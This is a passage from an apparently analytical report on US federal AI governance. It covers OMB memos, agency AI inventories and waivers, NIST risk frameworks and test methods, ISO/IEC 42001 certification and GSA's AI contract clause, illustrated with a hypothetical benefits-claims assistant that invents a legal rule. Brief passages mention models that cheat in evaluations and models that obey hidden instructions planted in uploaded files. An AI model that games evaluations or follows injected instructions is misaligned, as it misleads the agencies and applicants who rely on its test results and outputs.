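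M-25-21 wouldn't have applied to MiDAS because it was a state system. The same system at a federal agency might not be covered either, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and much of MiDAS appears to have worked that way.

The Small Business Administration is now using AI to look for fraud in a similar setting. In January 2026, it signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general considers the use high-impact, but managers replied that it did not qualify, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so the inspector general has the better reading, unless investigators establish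 each case from other evidence. The agency had already announced in July that it was expanding the work and that the tools would support criminal enforcement and the recovery of money (SBA, 2026). Nothing public suggests that the Palantir system makes MiDAS's errors, but nobody outside the agency can check, because the pilot was missing from its AI inventory.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

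An agency can lawfully forgo the practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact, issuing a waiver or running a pilot. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to waive a practice, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Some agencies have stricter standards for waivers. The National Archives, for instance, allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

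Agencies have barely used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of the compliance plans due in September 2025. Most described a procedure for waivers, but none reported having approved one. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

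An agency running a pilot must let people opt in and out where possible, and must still apply the practices where practicable. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The benefits agency could reasonably run the assistant in one office for three months. If it still called the assistant a pilot after a year in ten offices, it would be avoiding the rules.

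The 2024 memo also allowed extensions of up to a year. Agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting rights or safety in that year's inventory, and OMB granted extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 has no extension procedure, so an agency that was not ready in April 2026 was supposed to grant a waiver or switch the system off.

### What agencies have done

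Agencies were slow to carry out AI rules well before these memos. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho traced 45 requirements from the AI in Government Act and two executive orders of the first Trump administration. Using public information, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half the agencies they examined had not published an inventory of AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Public evidence can understate what agencies do internally, but agencies were required to publish these inventories.

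Most agencies now publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, more than double the 1,757 first reported for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69%, because agencies later added more uses to the 2024 list. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 after it began including research projects, and told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. The total leaves out the military and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI separately.

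Agencies classed 445 of these uses, about 12%, as high-impact. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies explained over half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

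In agencies' inventories, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An empty field does not prove that an agency skipped the practice, and agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline. But an agency that had tested a system could normally report that easily.

When the deadline passed in April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, completed the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA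 said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matters most here because its tools can help decide whom officers stop or detain. In January 2026 its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was using the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify in the field although the app's impact assessment was unfinished, FedScoop reported. DHS updated its AI inventory in July, three months late, and filled in most of the missing fields for its 50 or more high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.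 But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields for a licence-plate reader and reclassified it as a pilot, though it had been in operation since September 2025.

Some of the July changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond since 2019. There is no public evidence that the new rules caused the retirement. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE fell short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

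Inventories also depend on agencies to list their own systems. Records released through litigation show that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public DHS inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. An inventory can also include systems that are not AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked two cybersecurity entries in an earlier DHS inventory and found that one was not AI. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

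GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) helps to explain the gaps. It examines 13 purchases at four agencies in depth, a sample too small to represent the whole government. Officials at Veterans Affairs who were buying a system to speed up benefits decisions, much like the claims assistant, said they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a planning tool quickly and ordered it through an existing contract, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after award. The General Services Administration was buying maintenance software when the supplier added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so the next office could easily repeat FEMA's mistake. All four agreed to start collecting these lessons.

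AI expertise is scarce across the government. Brookings counted only 160 federal job postings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI skills between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Contractors built or helped build the systems behind 72% of deployed uses for which agencies said who built the system. An agency that uses a contractor's system often depends on the contractor for evidence about it. The IRS has also struggled to keep up with its hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

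### Do the practices slow useful tools or turn into paperwork?

Critics say the practices delay tools that would help people. The disability applicant waiting in the backlog is harmed by delay too, and OPM's chief information officer wrote in August that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Critics also complain that agencies fill in forms without making anything safer.

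There is little evidence that the required practices delay AI adoption. Nearly 60% of uses with a known status were still in pilots or earlier stages, but Brookings links slow adoption to scarce talent, cautious managers, and funding and procurement problems. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, which they blamed on market research and approvals. The seven practices apply to only an eighth of all uses, so they can't account for much of the slow adoption. The near absence of waivers also suggests that the practices cause little delay, since an agency can request one when a practice would seriously obstruct critical operations. This is weak evidence, though, because relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than defending a waiver.

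For a system like the claims assistant, the work of testing also looks small compared with the harm a fault could do. If a specialist spends half an hour on each of 2,000 test claims, the test takes 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year for one person. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, a fault that adds one wrong refusal per hundred claims would harm 1,000 applicants in the first year. The same test would be a waste for a tool that searches old memos, and OMB doesn't require it there. OMB also tells agencies to keep the practices proportionate to the risk and to streamline approvals for similar uses.

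The complaint about paperwork is better supported. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, 90% of entries in DHS's 2024 inventory left three important questions unanswered, on adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups and appeals. The completed fields of 2026 are an improvement, but a statement that testing took place does not give the error rate. OMB does not require agencies to publish the test results or the impact assessment. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such memos "intermediate instruments", needed to turn broad principles into working structures and procedures. The DHS record shows that agencies can follow procedures badly, but the principles alone would have given auditors nothing to check. The Small Business Administration's inspector general could challenge the fraud pilot only because OMB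 had written a definition of high-impact AI that covers it.

An agency must meet all seven duties for a use just above the high-impact threshold and none for a use just below it. An official with a deadline therefore has a strong incentive to argue that the AI merely informs a decision. If that argument succeeded for the claims assistant, the agency would no longer have to test it on long scans or meet any of the other duties.

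## What can NIST and other standards bodies add?

An agency that must test the claims assistant has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough, because OMB leaves both decisions to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and does not regulate AI, offers plenty of help in deciding what to measure but very little in deciding how good the result must be.

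NIST's main document on managing AI risk is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which Congress called for in 2020. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can follow it voluntarily. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

### One invented rule, four functions

Suppose the claims assistant recommends refusing an applicant who "did not submit a specialist's report within 60 days of diagnosis", and no such rule exists. Language models often produce fluent false statements like this, which NIST calls confabulation. An experienced caseworker would probably notice the error, but a new one with forty files to clear might miss it.

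The agency governs the risk by deciding who is responsible for it. The head of claims policy might be a better choice than the IT department, because the harm is legal rather than technical. The agency could also ban refusals based on any rule the caseworker can't find in the regulations, and let the responsible official suspend the assistant. NIST intends governing to be part of the other three functions.

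The agency maps the risk by working out where the model is likely to invent rules and whom those rules would hurt. The model has probably learned from text about many benefit programmes, including state schemes and repealed rules, so its answers about rare conditions and recently changed rules deserve the most suspicion. Applicants refused because of a false rule lose income, and those wrongly given an award may be told to repay it years later.

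The agency's lawyers then measure the error rate by checking every legal statement in 600 drafts against the regulations. They find an invented rule in 18 drafts, or 3%. The agency also needs the caseworkers' own error rate for comparison, though NIST warns that human baselines are hard to standardise because AI does the work differently. Caseworkers may cite the wrong rule in 1% of their own letters, but mostly because they misread real rules, which a supervisor knows how to spot.

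To manage the risk, the agency acts on the result. The integrator might make the software reject any draft whose citation doesn't match an approved database of regulations. In a second test, invented rules fall to 3 in 600, but the assistant now sometimes cites real rules that don't apply. The agency might therefore let the assistant list missing evidence in every case but recommend decisions only in common ones. The agency might also keep checking a sample each month.

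Managing risk also includes responding when something goes wrong, and NIST's guidance on that is still at an early stage. More than 400 people attended its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. If a model update caused a system to repeatedly invent rules, the agency, the integrator and the developer could each reasonably expect another to investigate.

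NIST says the actions under the four functions "do not constitute a checklist", and it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An agency that measured the 3% rate, recorded it and launched the assistant anyway could say it had followed the framework, as could an agency that withdrew the assistant.

### From general advice to test methods

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, it released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The generative AI profile covers twelve risks, from confabulation to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. One of these, checking the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during monitoring,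 would catch the 60-day rule. NIST doesn't specify how many citations to check or how many may be false.

The guidance of 2025 and 2026 deals more with how to run a test. Some of it has unfamiliar titles because President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, existing legal definitions stay the same for now, so the change doesn't affect which systems OMB's memos cover. CAISI has a new name too, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The centre leads evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, but its advice on testing methods is also useful for ordinary purchases.

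The most relevant document for buyers is AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI recommends these tests particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and invites comments from procurement specialists. It also warns that benchmarks can't meet every objective. A benchmark of 500 questions on benefits law could measure how often a model invents a rule, but it wouldn't show whether caseworkers tend to believe the invented rules.

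NIST has published other methods for that second question. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage way to design an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The benefits agency could combine a benchmark with a session in which caseworkers process real files, and collect data on accuracy and reliance from both. In an earlier pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) tried to combine different kinds of evidence using "measurement trees", which join separate results into a summary.

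CAISI's newest draft concerns uplift, the difference AI makes to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 24 November. Researchers often use uplift studies to find out whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous. The benefits agency's trial of caseworkers with and without the assistant's drafts would have the same basic design.

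NIST also has a way to get these methods into purchasing. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA and its partner agencies evaluate models on USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work will produce guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. These guidelines and tools could help an office with no engineers more than another general framework would.

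### Security controls for AI

To help secure AI systems, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that agencies already use for federal information systems. These controls include limiting each user's access and approving changes before anyone makes them. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes five planned overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

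NIST is behind schedule. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. By its October 2026 update, it had produced only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, so the overlay would supplement them. The claims assistant belongs under generative assistants, for which NIST has not published an outline.

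A finished overlay would help against hidden instructions in uploaded files or tampering with the database of regulations. It would help less with invented rules, because a model can make up a rule even when nobody has attacked it and every security control is working.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists only one finished publication, AI 100-2, a 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning. In November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft version focused on AI agents. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes an older draft, AI 800-1, for developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models. Two published reports, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, cover the statistics of benchmarks and the monitoring of deployed systems.

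| NIST document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risk in any organisation | Final since January 2023, under revision |
| Generative AI profile | Twelve risks of generative AI | Final since July 2024 |
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Final since March 2025; draft successor open for comment until 18 December |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of developers' models | Second public draft, January 2025 |
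| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Initial public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 and 800-4 | Benchmark statistics; monitoring after deployment | Published reports, 2026 |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Customised assessments | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Initial public draft; comments until 22 February 2027 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Security controls | Concept paper and one annotated outline |
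| Critical infrastructure profile | AI in critical infrastructure | Concept note, April 2026 |

An agency can use a draft, but a contract that cites one should give the draft's date, because NIST may change the text after the parties sign.

### A certificate is not a test result

The integrator might answer a question about invented rules with a certificate. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. To earn it, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Auditors from an independent certification body then read the company's records, interview staff and check that the company follows its procedures.

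Some standards instead test the product against a pass mark. Under US safety rules for bicycle helmets, testers strap a helmet to a dummy head and drop it onto an anvil. The helmet fails if the head's peak acceleration exceeds 300 times that of gravity. The result depends on the helmet, however well or badly the company is run.

Suppose two certified integrators bid for the claims assistant. One firm's product invents a rule in 0.5% of drafts and the other's does so in 8%. The second firm has assessed this risk, decided that anything under 10% is tolerable because caseworkers review the drafts, and discussed the figure every quarter. An auditor could find that both firms conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate may also cover only part of a business, and a developer's certificate for its model service would not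 cover the integrator's filter or the agency's forms.

The certificate still has some value to the agency because a certified firm should have a record of its risk assessment and of what it did about the results. The agency can therefore ask specifically for the 8% figure instead of wondering whether anyone measured it. Accepting the certificate in place of those records would be a mistake.

NIST has started work on a testing standard that sets no pass mark. In 2025 it published an outline for a document meant to help practitioners design suitable tests and to complement ISO/IEC's testing standards. European bodies are separately writing standards to support the EU's AI Act.

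### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A president or OMB can make NIST's advice binding on agencies. Biden told OMB in Order 14110 to base its minimum practices partly on the NIST framework. Several of those practices remain in M-25-21, so agencies now have to do some things that NIST first suggested.

In a solicitation, an agency can ask bidders to report results using a named NIST method and score bidders on their answers. Those answers will bind the winner only if the contract includes them.

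A long-standing Defense Department contract clause requires contractors to protect sensitive information according to NIST's SP 800-171, which does not bind private firms by itself. AI guidance is harder to adopt this way. A contractor can breach a duty to encrypt a file, but it is hard to say what would breach a duty to "follow the AI Risk Management Framework", because the framework's actions are not a checklist. The benefits agency would do better to require a specific test, such as checking every legal citation in 600 drafts, with the full results due before launch.

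Congress can also give NIST's work legal force. Federal information security law requires agencies to meet a standard that directs them to the controls in SP 800-53. The AI overlays will not automatically have the same status, since NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

A legal safe harbour gives firms a reason to follow guidance without requiring them to. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change the terms of this defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

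### Is the science ready for pass marks?

One argument for fixed thresholds is that an agency already needs some limit on errors to decide whether to launch the assistant, even if nobody writes it down. An unwritten limit is easy to loosen when the backlog is long and the supplier has already been paid. It also lets two agencies reach opposite conclusions from the same 3% error rate.

Opponents can cite the testers themselves. CAISI wrote in January 2026 that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI testers, covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of safeguards. Scores can also be misleading, and CAISI has published research on models that cheat in evaluations. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that grades models on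 reserved data to stop developers tuning them to known questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises the issue of reliability. An average score can hide that an agent does a task correctly one day and fails at it the next.

Showing that a system meets a strict limit also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the assistant invents a rule in fewer than 1% of drafts, the agency needs 299 drafts in a row with no invented rules, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty. For a limit of one in 10,000, the agency needs nearly 30,000 error-free drafts in a row.

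Those figures are valid only if each draft is independent evidence. If the agency runs 100 files three times each, and the assistant tends to repeat its errors on the same file, the agency learns little more from the 300 drafts than it would from 100. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit statistical models, which can separate the difficulty of the questions from the randomness of the answers. If a rule set a pass mark but no counting method, suppliers could choose the method that made their results look best.

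In June 2026, NIST researchers extended the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for securing AI through continuous monitoring and updates. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test at launch as permanent, but it doesn't rule out requiring the supplier to meet a threshold again with each new version.

The objections are much stronger against a national pass mark for general-purpose models than against an agency's limit for one use. Nobody has established how scores on a cyber test correspond to real damage, and new models can make a fixed test obsolete within months. The benefits agency has an easier problem because its lawyers can say whether a rule exists, its own letters provide a baseline, and it can estimate the harm from a wrong refusal. It could set a 1% limit in the contract now. For model risk, a common method of testing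 and reporting seems more realistic for now than a common score.

### The topics the White House wants removed

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration argued that government should not use AI policy to restrict speech or promote a social agenda. This concern is reasonable because voluntary guidance can end up in contracts and state laws. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a supplier that wants federal business might suppress lawful opinions to be safe. A framework without politically contested terms might also last longer when governments change.

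One objection to the instruction is that the White House chose the deletions in advance, whereas NIST wrote the framework through public drafts, workshops and comments. The larger objection is that some of the listed material overlaps with ordinary quality control. If the assistant overlooks evidence in 2% of letters written in English and 9% of letters translated from Spanish, it works badly for some applicants, whatever NIST calls the problem. In 2025, OMB dropped its general requirement to test for such differences, so NIST's advice on them is now more important.

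Civil rights groups have continued to press NIST on evaluation. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they praised CAISI's work on AI 800-2 and asked for a stronger, broader document.

More than sixteen months after the instruction, NIST has not published a revised framework. Its website quotes the instruction and describes a new version as "in progress". The 2023 text, which is still available, lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the Action Plan doesn't mention that phrase. NIST could therefore remove its advice on workforce diversity and keep its advice on measuring unequal error rates. The benefits agency would lose little from that, but it would lose a good deal if NIST also removed the advice on error rates. The advice that applies to invented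 rules should survive either way, because the generative AI profile treats confabulation separately from misinformation campaigns.

### Does adoption change outcomes?

No public study appears to show that organisations using the NIST framework or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI failures. A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters wouldn't show whether the standards reduce failures, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt standards.

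Research on ISO 14001, an older standard for environmental management, gives some grounds for optimism. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that certified ones complied better with air pollution law. They tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. But those facilities also faced government inspectors and legal limits on pollution. An AI supplier usually has no equivalent limit on invented rules unless its customer sets one.

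Contractors may not follow a standard if no one inspects their work. The Defense Department required its contractors to implement the security requirements in SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, but largely let them assess themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. The department has since begun to phase in outside assessments for some contracts.

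CAISI's agreement with GSA could eventually produce better evidence about AI. If agencies on USAi measured error rates the same way before and after adopting a practice, researchers could see whether the practice affected those rates.

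## What must suppliers disclose and promise in federal AI contracts?

If the benefits agency bought the claims assistant today, the integrator's safety promises would come mostly from three documents. OMB's buying memo, M-25-22, covers AI contracts in general. A second OMB memo, M-26-04, lists documents that agencies must request when they buy a large language model. The third is a GSA contract clause, in force since 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA wrote it for its government-wide contracts, such as the Federal Supply Schedule. The clause can apply if the agency orders the assistant through one of those contracts. If the agency runs its own competition and signs its own contract, then of the three, only the two memos apply, unless it copies GSA's text.

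### The verbs in M-25-22

Vought wrote "must" for some terms and something weaker for others, and the difference decides what a hurried contracting officer can leave out.

| Subject | Wording in M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Spotting high-impact uses early | Agencies "must identify" foreseeable uses and, "to the greatest extent practicable", make a first decision on whether any is high-impact |
| Telling bidders about a high-impact use | "When practicable, agencies must disclose" it; they "must inform" bidders of the documents they will need |
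| Training on government data | Agency processes "should address" contracts that "permanently prohibit" it without the agency's explicit consent |
| Portability | Solicitations "should include" protections against dependence on one supplier; contracts "must include terms that address" the subject |
| Independent evaluation | Suppliers "must provide the access and time necessary" |
| The supplier's test procedures | Contracts "must detail" them |
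| The supplier's test results | Agencies must require them if the supplier runs the agency's evaluation, in enough detail to verify or reproduce, "if practicable" |
| Standards for new versions | Agencies are "encouraged to require" them |
| Notice of new AI features | Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring it |

The ban on training covers non-public data that an agency puts into a system and the system's outputs. On a strict reading, the ban is recommended rather than required, but an agency would be foolish to leave it out. Claim files contain medical histories, and a model trained on them might reveal a detail to a stranger. Training would also undermine the agency's tests, because the next version of the model could have memorized the test claims.

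A contract's portability terms only have to "address" the risk of dependence on a supplier. A right to export 100,000 claim histories as scanned images would technically meet this requirement, but the next supplier could do very little with them. Vought suggests better terms, including rights to code and models produced under the contract and a duty to pass on knowledge to a successor.

The right to an independent evaluation is the firmest of the safety terms. Vought also lets an agency have the supplier run the evaluation, provided the agency watches closely and gets detailed results. This is the only place where the memo requires an agency to obtain a supplier's test results. Because they would come from the agency's own evaluation, they would show how the assistant handles disability claims but would not include the tests the developer ran before releasing the model.

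Suppliers also use AI that the agency did not order. For instance, the integrator might have a chatbot write its quarterly monitoring report on the claims assistant. Vought told agencies to decide for themselves whether a solicitation should require bidders to disclose such uses.

### Order 14319 and the documents about bias

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for those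 judgements or can readily see them. A developer may therefore apparently sell a slanted model if it discloses the slant.

OMB turned the principles into purchasing terms with M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. In every solicitation for a language model, agencies "must request" four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates proper from improper uses
- a model, system or data card
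- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox will do

Large developers usually publish the first three items anyway, so the list adds little work for them and gives the agency little that it could not have found online. The card is the only item likely to contain safety tests. OMB notes that cards often include identified risks, the steps taken to reduce them and benchmark scores, but it sets no minimum contents. A developer could satisfy the request with a card that gives the overall rate at which the model obeys hidden instructions but omits the finding about long scans.

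An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model. OMB's optional list includes the instructions built into the model, the kinds of output its filters block, any training done outside the United States, any changes made to comply with foreign regulation, and the methods and results of bias evaluations. The list also includes red-teaming, but only to find biased output. OMB wanted any extra request to focus on matters "directly relevant to the Principles", so an agency has no obvious basis for asking whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

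Truth-seeking has uses outside politics, however. An assistant that refuses an applicant under an invented 60-day rule is not truthful, so the benefits agency has good reason to request one of OMB's optional items, scores comparing a model's honesty and accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The agency can also use the documents to choose between bidders on grounds other than bias, provided the solicitation lists those grounds. M-26-04 covers any language model an agency buys, whatever the use, so it applies to the claims assistant, unlike the 2024 red-team rule. The exception is a model taken under a free, open-source licence, for which OMB only recommends checks before use.

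OMB wrote that when an agency buys through a reseller or integrator, what the agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. But the agency can ask the integrator about its own additions, such as filters, system instructions and further training of the model. A benefits agency, for example, could find out what the integrator's filter does even if the developer refused to answer questions.

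OMB also advised agencies to label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label helps an agency terminate the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation, and it could matter in a later case over false statements.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Both criticisms fit the text. A common bias test compares a model's answers to paired prompts, such as a request for an essay in favour of a tax and another for an essay against it. A supplier that chooses the pairs can avoid the topics on which its model does badly. The only deadline for changing existing contracts is the next option to extend, so a long contract with no options might never change.

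### How GSA's clause changed

GSA published the first draft of its AI data-safeguarding clause on 6 March 2026, with an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing list of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The draft would have banned foreign AI, including components that non-US firms developed or controlled. Suppliers would have had to disclose every AI system they used on the contract within 30 days of award. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own discretionary policies, a requirement related to the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The supplier would also have been liable for any outside firm whose AI it used, even if that firm had never agreed to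 the clause.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA issued a substantially revised draft on 17 June. It added protection for trade secrets and for suppliers' existing intellectual property, a cap on one kind of liability, and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised draft covers fewer contractors, but another law firm, PilieroMazza, judged the duties "far more detailed and enforceable" for those still covered.

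GSA published the June draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), inviting comments until 3 August and leaving open whether it would use a deviation, formal rulemaking or both. It started with a class deviation, issued at the end of September. Will reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of comments, but GSA has set no dates.

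| Subject | March 2026 draft | Changes on the way | Clause in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | June: only language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; suppliers' internal AI is generally outside |
| Data rights | Government owns its inputs, outputs and custom work; suppliers may not train on them | June: narrower licence for the government, clearer ownership for suppliers | Broader definition of suppliers' own material; new definition of records that reveal how the government works |
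| Flowdown | Contractor answers for every outside AI provider | June: duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Model-change notice | Within seven days of identifying a harmful change; 30 or 15 days to try a successor model | Time limits the same in March and October | Same limits, with a separate rule for models that an outside provider retires |
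| Government testing | Automated tests of the deployed system at any time; supplier must provide the tools | Duty to provide tools softened after March | Government may run its own tests; supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Open models | No exception; foreign AI banned | June: checks on foreign ownership based on risk | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components; models that publish only their weights get no exception |
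| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | June: same wording | At any time |

### What the critics wanted and what they got

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many about who should be responsible for a model the contractor did not build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) collects the main comments.

Palantir, which sells a software platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. GSA went ahead with the rule but narrowed the group of firms that a contractor must vet from everyone in the model's supply chain to subcontractors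 that handle government data. The contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet them, and it remains responsible for carrying out the clause. This seems right, because Palantir can't retrain another firm's model but does choose which models to offer and can test or drop them, and the purchasing agency has no contract with anyone else.

Nvidia had nearly the opposite complaint, fearing that GSA would place duties on developers who publish a model for anyone to download and never see the government's data. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the June duties had to reach the whole supply chain, including firms outside the main contract. Nvidia argued that open publishers could not comply, so agencies would lose access to open models. It also submitted a letter from more than 230 companies, including Microsoft,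 Meta, Google and OpenAI, defending open models.

GSA largely accepted this argument when it tied flowdown to the handling of data, but it gave "open-weight" models no exception from the foreign-control terms. Most of the models that people call open are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters but not the data behind them. To count as "fully open", a model's developer must publish its architecture, parameters, code and datasets, including the training data, and few developers publish their training data.

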